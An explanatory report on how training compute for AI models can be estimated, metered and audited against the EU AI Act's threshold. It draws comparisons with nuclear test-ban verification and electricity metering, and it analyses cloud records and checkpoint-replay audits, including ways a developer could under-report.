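Developers can also choose whichever accepted method gives the lower figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware estimate was 16% higher than the estimate from parameters and tokens. With the same gap, a smaller run might be estimated at 0.93 × 10^25 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP from hardware. Both figures could be within 30% of the true value, but only the hardware estimate would trigger a notification.

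One of the Commission's worked examples depends on a similar choice. It estimates the compute for an image model from 200,000 hours on A100 chips, a rounded peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result, 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, is slightly above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, although the Commission rounds it to 10^23. At 30% utilisation, the low end of Epoch AI's typical range, the total would be 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The Commission does not give an uncertainty for the assumed 50% or define "GPU utilisation" in its formula. Monitoring tools use that name for a different figure, which can be much higher.

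The Commission's conditions for using the simpler formula, six times parameters times tokens, can also allow errors larger than 30%. Under a footnote, a language model is large enough for the formula if its parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input. Llama 3.1 405B meets this condition at any realistic length, since it has 405 billion parameters and a twelfth of 131,072 tokens is about 11,000. But at that length, the formula omits attention operations equal to about 67% of the operations it counts. The omission passes 30% at about 59,000 tokens. The footnote seems to mistakenly use the number of parameters in place of the model's width. Llama's width is 16,384, which is not far above 11,000, so a test based on width would have flagged the problem.

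### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long dispute over a limit of this kind. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which restricted underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both sides observed it from 1976 but did not ratify it until 1990, and much of the argument in between was about whether the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

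American analysts estimated the yields by measuring the size of seismic waves at distant stations and converting it into kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known yield. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so they expressed the uncertainty as a factor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, compared the available methods and gave their uncertainty factors at 95% confidence.

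| Method | Factor of uncertainty | Range of estimates for a true yield of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic methods in routine use | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Seismic methods using more types of wave | 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| Seismic methods with a calibrated test site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, an on-site method | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

Part of the uncertainty was random. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows that combining independent methods reduces this part. Two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 give a combined uncertainty of a factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5.

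The rest came from geology, and averaging could not remove it. The American formula relied mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder, harder rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits more of it, so the same explosion looks larger. The problem was already known from a 1965 American test in Alaska, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons when the announced yield was 80.

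In 1977, the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring service agreed that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed a correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, it chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. The estimates stayed too high, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. JCGM's guide warns against building a safety margin into a correction. It advises analysts to correct for a known bias as accurately as they can and keep any safety margin separate, so that others can see how large it is.

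The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests appeared to exceed it by the same methods. Random scatter was enough to explain these results, since about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure above the limit. An estimate with a factor-of-two uncertainty would have to exceed about 268 kilotons to show a violation with 95% confidence. With a factor of 1.3, about 187 kilotons would be enough.

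The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported the sceptics' view that a factor-of-two uncertainty made the treaty basically unverifiable. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* also described remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the uncertainty because they expected to detect repeated tests above the limit and thought a single undetected one would bring little military advantage.

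The Reagan administration demanded on-site measurement with CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. An error of one metre in the distance to the device could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

CORRTEX also required foreign personnel at the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine agree and argue that the administration used the issue to delay a complete test ban. However, van der Vink had directed the Office's study, so the two sources are not independent.

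In 1988, the two countries tried the methods together. At a test in Nevada, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. American officials said the true yield was below 150. All these figures are consistent within a factor of 1.3. The ratified treaty provided for both methods at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It also allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, because designers could not predict yields exactly.

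An uncertainty factor of 1.3 at 95% confidence is close to the EU's 30% margin, if the Commission also meant 95% confidence. Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates of training compute have an uncertainty factor of 3 at 90% confidence, which makes them less accurate than the seismic estimates that critics rejected in the 1980s.

The treaty's uncertainty was also harder to exploit than the EU's margin. Even with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a country that secretly tested at 300 kilotons had only about a one-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or below. It had the same chance of being measured at 600 or more, and each further test increased the risk of exposure. Its rival took the measurement, so the country could not choose the error. Under the EU's rules, the developer makes the estimate and sees the result first, so it can decide whether to use the 30% margin in its own favour.

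## Could compute be metered with certified instruments, as electricity is?

An electricity supplier and its customer have opposite interests in the size of a bill, but both rely on a meter instead of their own estimates. The law sets how accurate the meter must be, who must test it and how its maker must seal it. Certified compute meters could similarly prevent developers from choosing which estimate to use. Accelerators already contain counters that could measure compute, but governments would have to create most of the rest of the system, starting with a reference for checking the counters.

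### What a FLOP figure could be traced to

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (entry 2.41, *metrological traceability*) calls a result traceable if an unbroken, documented series of calibrations connects it to a reference and the stated uncertainty includes what each calibration adds. A calibration compares an instrument with a better one. Suppose a national metrology institute measures power with an uncertainty of 0.01%. A calibration laboratory adds 0.05% when it compares its reference meter with the institute's, and a factory adds 0.2% when it compares a household meter with the laboratory's. Added in quadrature, these uncertainties come to about 0.21%, nearly all of it from the last comparison.

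Training compute is a count of operations, so no institute needs to keep a physical standard for it. The JCGM's International Vocabulary of Metrology also allows a measurement procedure to serve as the reference for a measurement. A developer could therefore trace its compute figure to a published counting rule and a procedure for applying it, but figures traced to different rules would not be comparable.

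JCGM expects each input to a calculation to be traceable, with effort in proportion to how much the input matters. In the hardware method, time is easy to measure well enough. Any laboratory can trace a clock to the second, and a clock that is wrong by a minute over a 60-day run changes the total by only about 0.001%. The peak rate also depends on a clock frequency, and on the number of arithmetic units on the chip. Utilisation accounted for 94% of the variance in the invented uncertainty budget above, so it should get most of the effort, but it has no established reference. Power readings are traceable to the watt, but converting joules into operations is a separate problem.

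JCGM warns that traceability does not guarantee that a measurement's uncertainty is small enough or that no mistakes were made. An auditor with perfectly calibrated counters would still get twice the true total if they used the chip's peak 8-bit throughput for a 16-bit run.

### A multiplication of known size

A matrix multiplication could serve as the reference that utilisation measurements lack. Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes 2MNK operations on any chip, which is why Pedersen and colleagues used matrix multiplications to test Nvidia's counters. If a measurement differs from that count, the cause must be the hardware or the instrument, not uncertainty about what the program was doing.

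A laboratory could calibrate a chip's counters by timing matrix multiplications of known size. Multiplying two square matrices 16,384 numbers wide takes 8.8 × 10^12 operations. If an H100 completes 25,000 of these multiplications in five minutes, it has performed 2.2 × 10^17 operations, which is 74.1% of its 16-bit peak. If its counters show 76%, they read about 2.6% too high, and the laboratory can record a correction factor of 0.975. The laboratory needs only the matrix sizes and a clock to find the true figure, and it can check the answers to confirm that the chip did the work.

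A chip's own count of its operations can be extremely accurate. Pedersen and colleagues predicted how many operations, including padding, Nvidia chips would execute when running the main family of matrix multiplication programs. In every case they tested, their predictions were within 1,000 operations of the profiler's count, which is less than one part in 100 million for matrices 4,096 wide. But the profiler is a diagnostic tool for short tests, so a continuous meter would have to rely on activity counters, which are less direct.

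The correction factor is accurate only for work that resembles the test. Padding varies with matrix size, and Nvidia's software selects from several multiplication programs according to size, number format and chip. It may also send TF32 work to the circuits for 16-bit numbers. A software update could change these choices, and so change the correction factor. A useful reference workload would therefore contain the mix of sizes and formats found in real training, and the calibration certificate would have to specify the software version.

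Any competent laboratory could repeat these tests, which is important because Pedersen and colleagues work for the company that makes the chips. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires in clause *6.5 Metrological Traceability* that a laboratory document the chain of calibrations behind its results. According to annex *A.3 Demonstrating Metrological Traceability*, accreditation bodies publish what each laboratory is accredited to measure. A laboratory could seek accreditation to measure operation counts on a particular chip. Under the policy of NIST, the US metrology institute, organisations are responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results, so the laboratory's accreditation would not by itself make a developer's declaration traceable.

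### How the law controls an electricity meter

The main European law is *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive. It justifies legal control of measuring instruments on the grounds that public interests such as taxation, fair trading and consumer protection depend on measurements.

The directive sets a maximum permissible error for meters under rated operating conditions. For an ordinary single-phase electricity meter between 5 and 30 °C, the limit is 3.5% in class A, 2% in class B and 1% in class C. At the most extreme temperatures, the limits rise to 9%, 4% and 2%. The manufacturer may not exploit these tolerances or systematically favour either party. A manufacturer whose class B meters all read 1.9% high would therefore break the law, even though each meter is within the limit. A developer that picks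 the lower of two permitted compute estimates is exploiting a tolerance in the same way.

In type approval, an approving body examines one or more specimens of a design and issues a certificate for the whole type. A European Economic Community directive required this for older induction meters, followed by an initial verification. Under the present law, the manufacturer must show that its meters conform, and some of the procedures require an independent organisation known as a notified body. The technical tests can come from international documents. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Communication in the framework of the implementation of Directive 2014/32/EU* (2017) lists R 46, OIML's recommendation on electricity meters, and specifies which of that directive's requirements it covers.

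Each meter is verified individually and given a mark or a certificate, and seals then protect it. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) describes how seals work on meters that are partly computers. A mechanical seal breaks if someone opens the housing. An electronic seal is a counter that nobody can reset and goes up by one whenever someone changes a setting that affects the measurement. The maker marks the counter's starting value on the meter, and if the displayed value differs, the meter no longer counts as verified. Stricter designs also keep an audit trail of the time of each change and the old and new values.

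OIML also requires the certificate to identify the meter's software, for example by version number or by a hash (a short code computed from the program, which changes if the program changes). Any modification needs a new identification, and the software must not have hidden or undocumented functions. In one of OIML's examples, an electricity meter accepts commands to read out its results and rejects all others. Changing its calibration factor requires flipping a switch inside the sealed housing.

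The directive applies when a new meter goes on sale and leaves later checks to national law. Once a meter is in use, inspectors can compare its software with its certificate or test the meter again.

### The same steps for a compute meter

| Step | Electricity meter | Possible compute meter | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Kilowatt-hour | Operations executed in each number format | Several competing counting rules |
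| Maximum permissible error | 1 to 3.5%, depending on class | A percentage of operations executed | The EU's 30% margin applies to a developer's estimate, not to an instrument |
| Type approval | Independent body certifies the design | Independent body tests sample chips on reference workloads | No class for computing in the EU directive |
| Initial verification | Test and mark before use | Each server runs a reference workload on installation | EU guidelines do not require it |
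| Seals | Sealed housing, event counter, audit trail | Signed readings and a log of driver changes | Administrators can pause Nvidia's monitoring software |
| Checks in service | Inspection or retesting under national law | Repeat the reference workload during a long run | EU guidelines do not require it |

The error limit looks the least difficult of these to meet. Based on tests by Pedersen and colleagues, the total from uncorrected H100 readings for a 16-bit run at 40% utilisation would be off by about 5%, slightly worse than a class A electricity meter. Correcting for padding would bring the error well under 1%. But the tests covered isolated multiplications, and a legal limit would have to hold for whole training runs.

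Seals are harder because the meter would be part of a general-purpose computer. OIML calls such a machine a universal device and accepts that fully securing its software may be impossible. It suggests digital signatures as an additional safeguard, so anyone can check that a reading is authentic. For compute, such signatures depend on tamper-resistant chips that can sign their own readings.

OIML also asks regulators to match the protection to the risk of fraud, which depends on the value of what is being measured, the motive to cheat, and whether anyone can repeat the measurement or check it later. Training compute is high-risk on all of these factors. At Heim's prices, the chip time alone for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $125 million, so nobody would repeat one to check the meter. The instrument also couldn't just halt if it found a fault in the middle of a run. For heat meters and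 other instruments that measure continuously, OIML's solution is for the software to check itself at intervals, raise an alarm if it finds a fault, and record when the fault occurred.

A more fundamental problem is that a compute meter would not measure the quantity the EU threshold uses, whereas an electricity meter measures what the customer is billed for. The compute meter would also count the recomputation and evaluations that the Commission excludes, and someone would have to subtract them using the developer's records. An electricity meter does not separate heating from lighting either, but if a tariff treats them differently, the supplier can fit a meter to each circuit. Developers could likewise run excluded work on separate chips, but this would not work for recomputation, which happens in the middle of training. Legislators could avoid the problem by setting the threshold in executed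 operations, as Casper and colleagues would.

Adding a new class of instrument to the law is also slow. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added meters for electric-vehicle charging and compressed-gas dispensers in March 2026, after the technical requirements had gone unchanged for more than 20 years. The law now covers 12 classes of instrument, from water meters to taximeters. Member states will apply the new rules only from October 2028, and some older certificates can stay valid until 2038. Nvidia tends to introduce a new chip design about every two years, so approvals on this schedule could arrive after the chips they were meant for were outdated.

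### How accurate are the power sensors in chips?

Most data-centre accelerators already contain one instrument that measures in physical units, a power sensor. The current flows through a resistor with a very small, known resistance. The chip measures the voltage across it, calculates the current and multiplies that by the supply voltage to get the power. If the resistance is 5% higher than its nominal value, every reading is 5% too high.

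Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of plus or minus 5 watts. Where they could attach an external meter, the error was closer to plus or minus 5%, or about 30 watts on a chip that draws 700. The error varied from card to card, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer.

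They also found that the sensor on an A100 or H100 measures power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds and reports the average. When they ran the same 325-millisecond program on an A100 several times, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Across nine test programs, the energy calculated from a single run was off by 39% on average. Longer and repeated runs, with short delays so that the sensor sampled different parts of the work, cut the average error to about 5%.

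Gaps in the sensor's sampling matter less for training than for a short program, because training lasts for weeks and the sensor eventually samples every phase of the work. The resistor error remains, but a laboratory could correct it, because each card's reading rose almost exactly in a straight line with the true power. Yang and colleagues calculated that, for the cards in their energy tests, applying each card's own slope and offset would remove nearly all the remaining error. Doing this for every chip in a cluster of 10,000 would be laborious, but if the cards' errors are independent, they would largely cancel out in the cluster's total anyway.

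Software updates can also change how the sensors' readings are averaged. On some Nvidia cards, one driver release shortened the averaging period from a second to a tenth of a second, and a later release changed the default back. In a certified meter, OIML's rules would have required a new software identification for each change. Yang and colleagues worked out the sensors' behaviour by experiment because Nvidia's documentation was vague and its software closed. An approving body could not accept that, because the rule against undocumented functions requires the manufacturer to explain them.

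Nvidia's data-centre chips also keep a running total of the energy they use. According to Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption* page, the total is in millijoules and starts from the last driver reload, but the page gives no accuracy figure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found no published accuracy specification for this counter on the A100. They adopted 5% as a working assumption, which is the figure Nvidia documents for power readings on much older chips. An auditor would also need a log of every driver reload, since each one resets the total to zero.

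MUC.DAI (2026), a research centre in Munich, reported that Nvidia's energy counters often return out-of-date values when software reads them more than ten times a second, and that their behaviour varies between machines. It recommends adding up power readings instead of relying on an unvalidated counter. But power readings are subject to the sampling gaps on the A100 and H100, so neither method is obviously better without a check against an external meter.

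Better instruments are available. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter to measure the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. The meter's stated accuracy was 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. With a range of 4,000 watts per channel, a reading of 1,000 watts would be accurate to about 2.3 watts, or 0.23%. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* gives an uncertainty of 2% for HDEEM, a system built into supercomputer nodes. Sensors built into graphics cards can also be accurate. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that an AMD card's sensor closely matched an open-source external meter, while an Nvidia card's readings missed brief dips in power.

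The directive's annex on electricity meters is for residential, commercial and light industrial use, so it would not automatically cover the supply to a large AI cluster, such as a site that draws 100 megawatts. A regulator that wanted certified energy data from such a site would have to specify the meters itself.

### An observatory on public clusters

The Open Compute Verification Observatory, proposed in 2026, is one way to start without new hardware or new laws. Publicly funded computing centres would publish readings from their chips, such as power, clock speed and temperature, and describe what each job was doing. Researchers could use these records to develop verification methods and look for ways to defeat those methods. Sites could later add network monitoring, external power and electromagnetic sensors, and signed hardware reports. The long-term aim is an international body for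 AI verification, similar to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures.

Public centres are the natural place to begin because they have large machines and are willing to explain what they run. Leading AI companies probably would not label their data, and independent researchers lack the machines. The proposal is to start with Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used for Apertus, which has more than 10,000 Grace-Hopper chips. Collecting the readings is feasible on a smaller scale. Wassermann and colleagues logged the energy counters of 208 H100s on a German university cluster every minute during four weeks of normal use.

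The project is modeled on Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. After Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019 with little official explanation, volunteers took about two months to build a network of receivers that tracks the satellites' clocks and orbits. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes their format.

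The proposal acknowledges that chips are different, because outsiders cannot pick up their readings with a receiver and a computing centre has to choose to record and release them. A cluster's operator can also alter the readings, invent them or replay old ones, whereas nobody was trying to deceive Galmon's volunteers. Voluntary membership would mostly attract the organisations that worry people least. It might even do harm if a company cited its participation as evidence of good faith while refusing real verification, or if governments came to regard the voluntary scheme as enough. The proposal accepts that the observatory could not support an international treaty on its own.

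As proposed, the observatory would begin by distinguishing training from inference and from work unrelated to AI, a task that does not require counting operations. To help with metering, it would also need reference workloads and calibrated external meters. The meters would be especially useful at Alps, which uses Grace-Hopper chips. On one such chip, Yang and colleagues found that the power sensor covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity, and that a reading labelled as the GPU's instantaneous power also included the power of the processor next to it. If several centres ran the same set of multiplications and published their counter readings beside those of a calibrated meter, they could measure how much chips of the same model differ. Regulators would need that figure to set a maximum permissible error.

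## Can an auditor confirm the compute declared for a known run?

Without certified meters, an auditor has to compare records, ask other companies for theirs, or repeat part of the training. How much these methods can prove depends on whether the developer might be over-reporting or under-reporting its compute. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Proof that it performed those operations would establish only a lower bound, because a developer that had performed 3 × 10^25 could supply the same proof. To rule out under-reporting, the auditor needs evidence that the developer performed no more operations than it declared.

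Lower bounds on a run's compute are easier to establish than upper bounds, because a developer can produce records of the work it did but has no similar way to show that it did no more. Lower bounds on other jobs can still help an auditor set an upper bound on the run. If a cluster could have performed at most 2 × 10^25 operations in two months, and the auditor confirms that at least 1.5 × 10^25 of them went into other jobs, the run used at most 5 × 10^24.

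### Comparing the developer's own estimates

Erben and colleagues suggest starting with figures the developer can already supply. The developer would estimate its compute once from the model's architecture and data and once from its hardware. The regulator could add a third estimate by inferring chip-hours from the energy used in training. If the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would consider the gap implausible and treat it as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs behind each estimate.

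Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the gap that triggers an alarm has to be larger than that, but a factor of ten is lenient near a legal threshold. An architecture estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a hardware estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not trigger the alarm, although the hardware estimate is five times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A careful developer could under-report compute without creating a gap between the architecture and hardware estimates. Consider a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which used 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million GPU-hours. An auditor could detect a false parameter count from the model's files. But if the developer reported only a fifth of the tokens and GPU-hours, the architecture estimate would fall to 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware estimate, at 40% utilisation, to 8.8 × 10^24. Both are below the threshold, and they agree as closely as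 the estimates from the true figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because a regulator without access to the hardware can only check the developer's statements against each other.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires technical documentation covering computing resources, energy use, training time, and the design of the model and its training process, which gives the regulator plenty of statements to compare. Article 91 lets the Commission request further documents and information. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to obtain access to the models it evaluates (Article 92) and order corrective measures (Article 93), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

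The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has limited capacity to follow them up because the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. A whistleblower could reveal that a developer had divided all its figures by five, which comparing those figures with one another would not show.

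### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the chips keeps its own records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with cloud companies and on their privacy policies to find out what those records contain.

| Type of record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
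| Billing: type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster: power use, network traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Server: chip utilisation, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Job: code, data, training settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing records cover everything the customer did on the rented chips, so they set an upper bound on the compute used by any single run. For this bound to hold, the auditor has to assume 100% utilisation rather than the average that Heim and colleagues use.

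At 100% utilisation, about 1,950 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days using 16-bit arithmetic, and about 975 could using 8-bit. An auditor with only billing records can therefore rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP if the customer rented fewer than 975 H100s for that period. If the customer rented 5,000, the auditor can conclude only that the run used less than 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Server records would lower this limit, for example to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips' counters showed 40% utilisation and the auditor knew that the arithmetic was 16-bit.

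The limit covers only the chips in the records. A customer could start training with one cloud company and continue with another, staying below a reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transfer into small amounts to avoid an automatic report. They suggest that cloud companies also record how fast a customer's cluster can compute, because a cluster big enough for a very large run would be noticeable before the total compute used was. Cloud companies also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in the run.

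Cloud records are most convincing when the cloud company and its customer are independent. The cloud company wants payment for every hour used and the customer doesn't want to pay for more, so both have a reason to check the bill. That check disappears when a developer such as Google owns its data centres. It is weaker when the two companies have close financial ties, and Heim and colleagues give OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic and Amazon, as examples from 2024. They warn that such ties give both companies unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and, in the longer term, rules that keep cloud companies sufficiently independent of their customers.

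The EU also faces a jurisdiction problem. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud company for records as proof of compliance, but a developer with something to hide could decline.

### Accounting for the other chip-hours

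An auditor can lower the limit further by finding out what else the customer did with the chips. Software can infer a job's type from its patterns of chip and network activity. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified which of ten model architectures a job used with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

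The auditor also needs to know how many chip-hours each of the other jobs should have taken. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a formula:

chip-hours accounted for = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose a developer used 10 million H100-hours and the auditor has verified other jobs totalling 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If those jobs ran at 30% utilisation, they took 9.4 million hours. The remaining 0.6 million hours could have supplied at most 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the run in question, well under the EU threshold. If the jobs ran at 50% utilisation, they took only 5.6 million hours, and the remaining 4.4 million could have supplied up to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. An auditor should therefore assume that the other jobs ran efficiently, as Baker and colleagues recommend. A developer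 that wants to hide part of a run has a reason to claim that they ran inefficiently.

The developer also has a reason to exaggerate the compute used by its other jobs. Baker and colleagues describe three ways it could do this: claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, submitting code with useless calculations that the chips never performed, and declaring inference whose outputs it could have predicted with less compute. They consider the useless calculations the hardest to detect. Each operation the developer falsely assigns to another job lets it hide one from the run being audited, so lower bounds on the other jobs' compute matter even though the auditor is concerned about under-reporting.

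### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can repeat some of the declared calculations to find out whether they took place, which billing records can't show. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) introduced a method for this, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it to enforcing rules on large training runs. The basic procedure has five steps.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and of the other values needed to resume training. It also records its settings and the order of the training data. Shavit calls the whole record a training transcript.
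2. The developer gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint and each batch of data. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the contents, but they expose any later change to a file.
3. Only after receiving the hashes does the auditor choose which segments to check. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The developer supplies the files for the chosen segments. The auditor checks them against the hashes, loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training on the declared data.
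5. The auditor compares the resulting weights with the checkpoint that the developer saved at the end of the segment.

The two sets of weights will rarely be identical, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a relative error:

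error = distance between recomputed and saved weights ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment

The error is the distance between the developer's final weights and the auditor's, divided by the average distance the weights moved during the two runs. If the weights moved by about 10 units and the two results are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. A tolerance that is too tight leads to false accusations, and one that is too loose leaves room for extra training. Auditors can set the tolerance by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results differ.

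Repeating the entire run would be the most thorough check, but it would take as much compute as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Developers would also object to handing over their data and weights. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The developer would load its files there, and the auditor would see only whether the hashes matched and the checks succeeded.

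### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Jia and colleagues were addressing ownership disputes. Someone who steals a model and claims to have trained it has done less computing than the true owner, so requiring proof that the work took place is enough to expose the thief. An under-reporting developer, by contrast, has done more computing than it admits. It also knows the true transcript and, as Shavit notes, might spend twice the cost of the original run on a convincing fake.

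The same checkpoints can still provide an upper bound on the training that went into the weights. If the first checkpoint contains only random numbers, and the declared training produces each later checkpoint from the one before, then the developer could not have added undeclared training at any point between them.

A developer might start from weights it had already trained and pass them off as random. Choi and colleagues would prevent this by calculating the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so the developer can't choose a convenient starting point and then find data to fit it. A developer could also declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated in a known way. Jia and colleagues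 would accept trained starting weights if they came with their own proof of training.

A developer could also join two runs together and declare only the end of the second, but the weights would then jump abruptly at the join. The developer could smooth the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints, but those would fail a test for memorization. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen. Choi and colleagues found that invented checkpoints showed no such advantage on the data that had supposedly produced them.

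The hardest case is a developer that trains on extra data as well as the declared data. The memory test can't detect the extra data because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. It can detect when a developer skips some of the declared data. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, testing 1% of the data was enough to distinguish a segment with 5% of its data missing from one with none missing. An auditor can therefore check every segment for overstated training with little computation, but has to repeat a segment to confirm that the developer understated the training in it.

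In those experiments, repeating segments exposed a segment with 50% more data of the same kind, and one with 5% more data of a different kind (computer code added to web text). But the model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Training it took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold.

### How many segments to check

If a run has n segments and one of them is false, an auditor who checks k at random has a k/n chance of catching it. If f segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is

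1 − (1 − f/n) × (1 − f/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − f/(n − k + 1))

Each bracketed term is the chance that the next segment checked is honest, given that all the earlier ones were. The table shows the results for a run with 1,000 segments.

| False segments | Check 10 | Check 30 | Check 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. The number of segments a developer has to falsify depends on how it hides the extra training. Suppose it used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but declared 9.6 × 10^24, or 9.6 × 10^21 for each of the 1,000 segments. If it spread the hidden compute evenly, every segment would contain 25% more training than declared, and checking any one of them could reveal the lie. If it put all the hidden compute into one segment, an auditor checking 30 would probably miss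 it. But that segment would contain 250 times as much undeclared training as declared, and the model's weights would probably change much more during it than during neighbouring segments. The auditor can measure that change for every segment without repeating any training.

The developer's best option is probably somewhere in between. With the hidden compute in 100 segments, each would contain 2.5 times as much undeclared training as declared. An auditor checking 30 segments would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of those 100. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, but that would hide little compute. They warn that a developer might disguise larger additions by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, which makes the weights move less.

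If a run used 5,000 H100s for 60 days, repeating 30 of its 1,000 segments would take about 216,000 chip-hours, or 18 days on 500 chips. At Heim's price of $1.80 an hour, this would cost about $390,000, or 3% of the cost of the run. If the run were divided into 10,000 shorter segments, 30 checks would cost a tenth as much and be just as likely to find a false segment if the same proportion were false, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. The weights alone would take up about eight petabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters stored in a 16-bit format.

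### What the checkpoints leave out

Checkpoints record changes to the weights, so they don't cover all the compute that the Commission counts. In the invented example used earlier to compare counting rules, parameter updates took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while rollouts and synthetic data brought the Commission's total to 1.1 × 10^25. An auditor who verified every update would have confirmed a figure below the threshold, even though the model's total was above it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking inference by rerunning a randomly chosen part of it. This could confirm that declared rollouts took place, but it would not reveal outputs that the developer generated, discarded and never declared.

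Choi and colleagues state that their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training. The developer therefore can't fix the dataset beforehand and calculate the starting weights from its hash.

The auditor also has to know that the checkpoints belong to the model people use, because a developer could keep an accurate transcript for a smaller run and release a different model. Baker and colleagues would therefore require any model used for large-scale inference to have a declared training history. An auditor could check that history by comparing the weights in use with the last checkpoint.

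### Current errors and overheads

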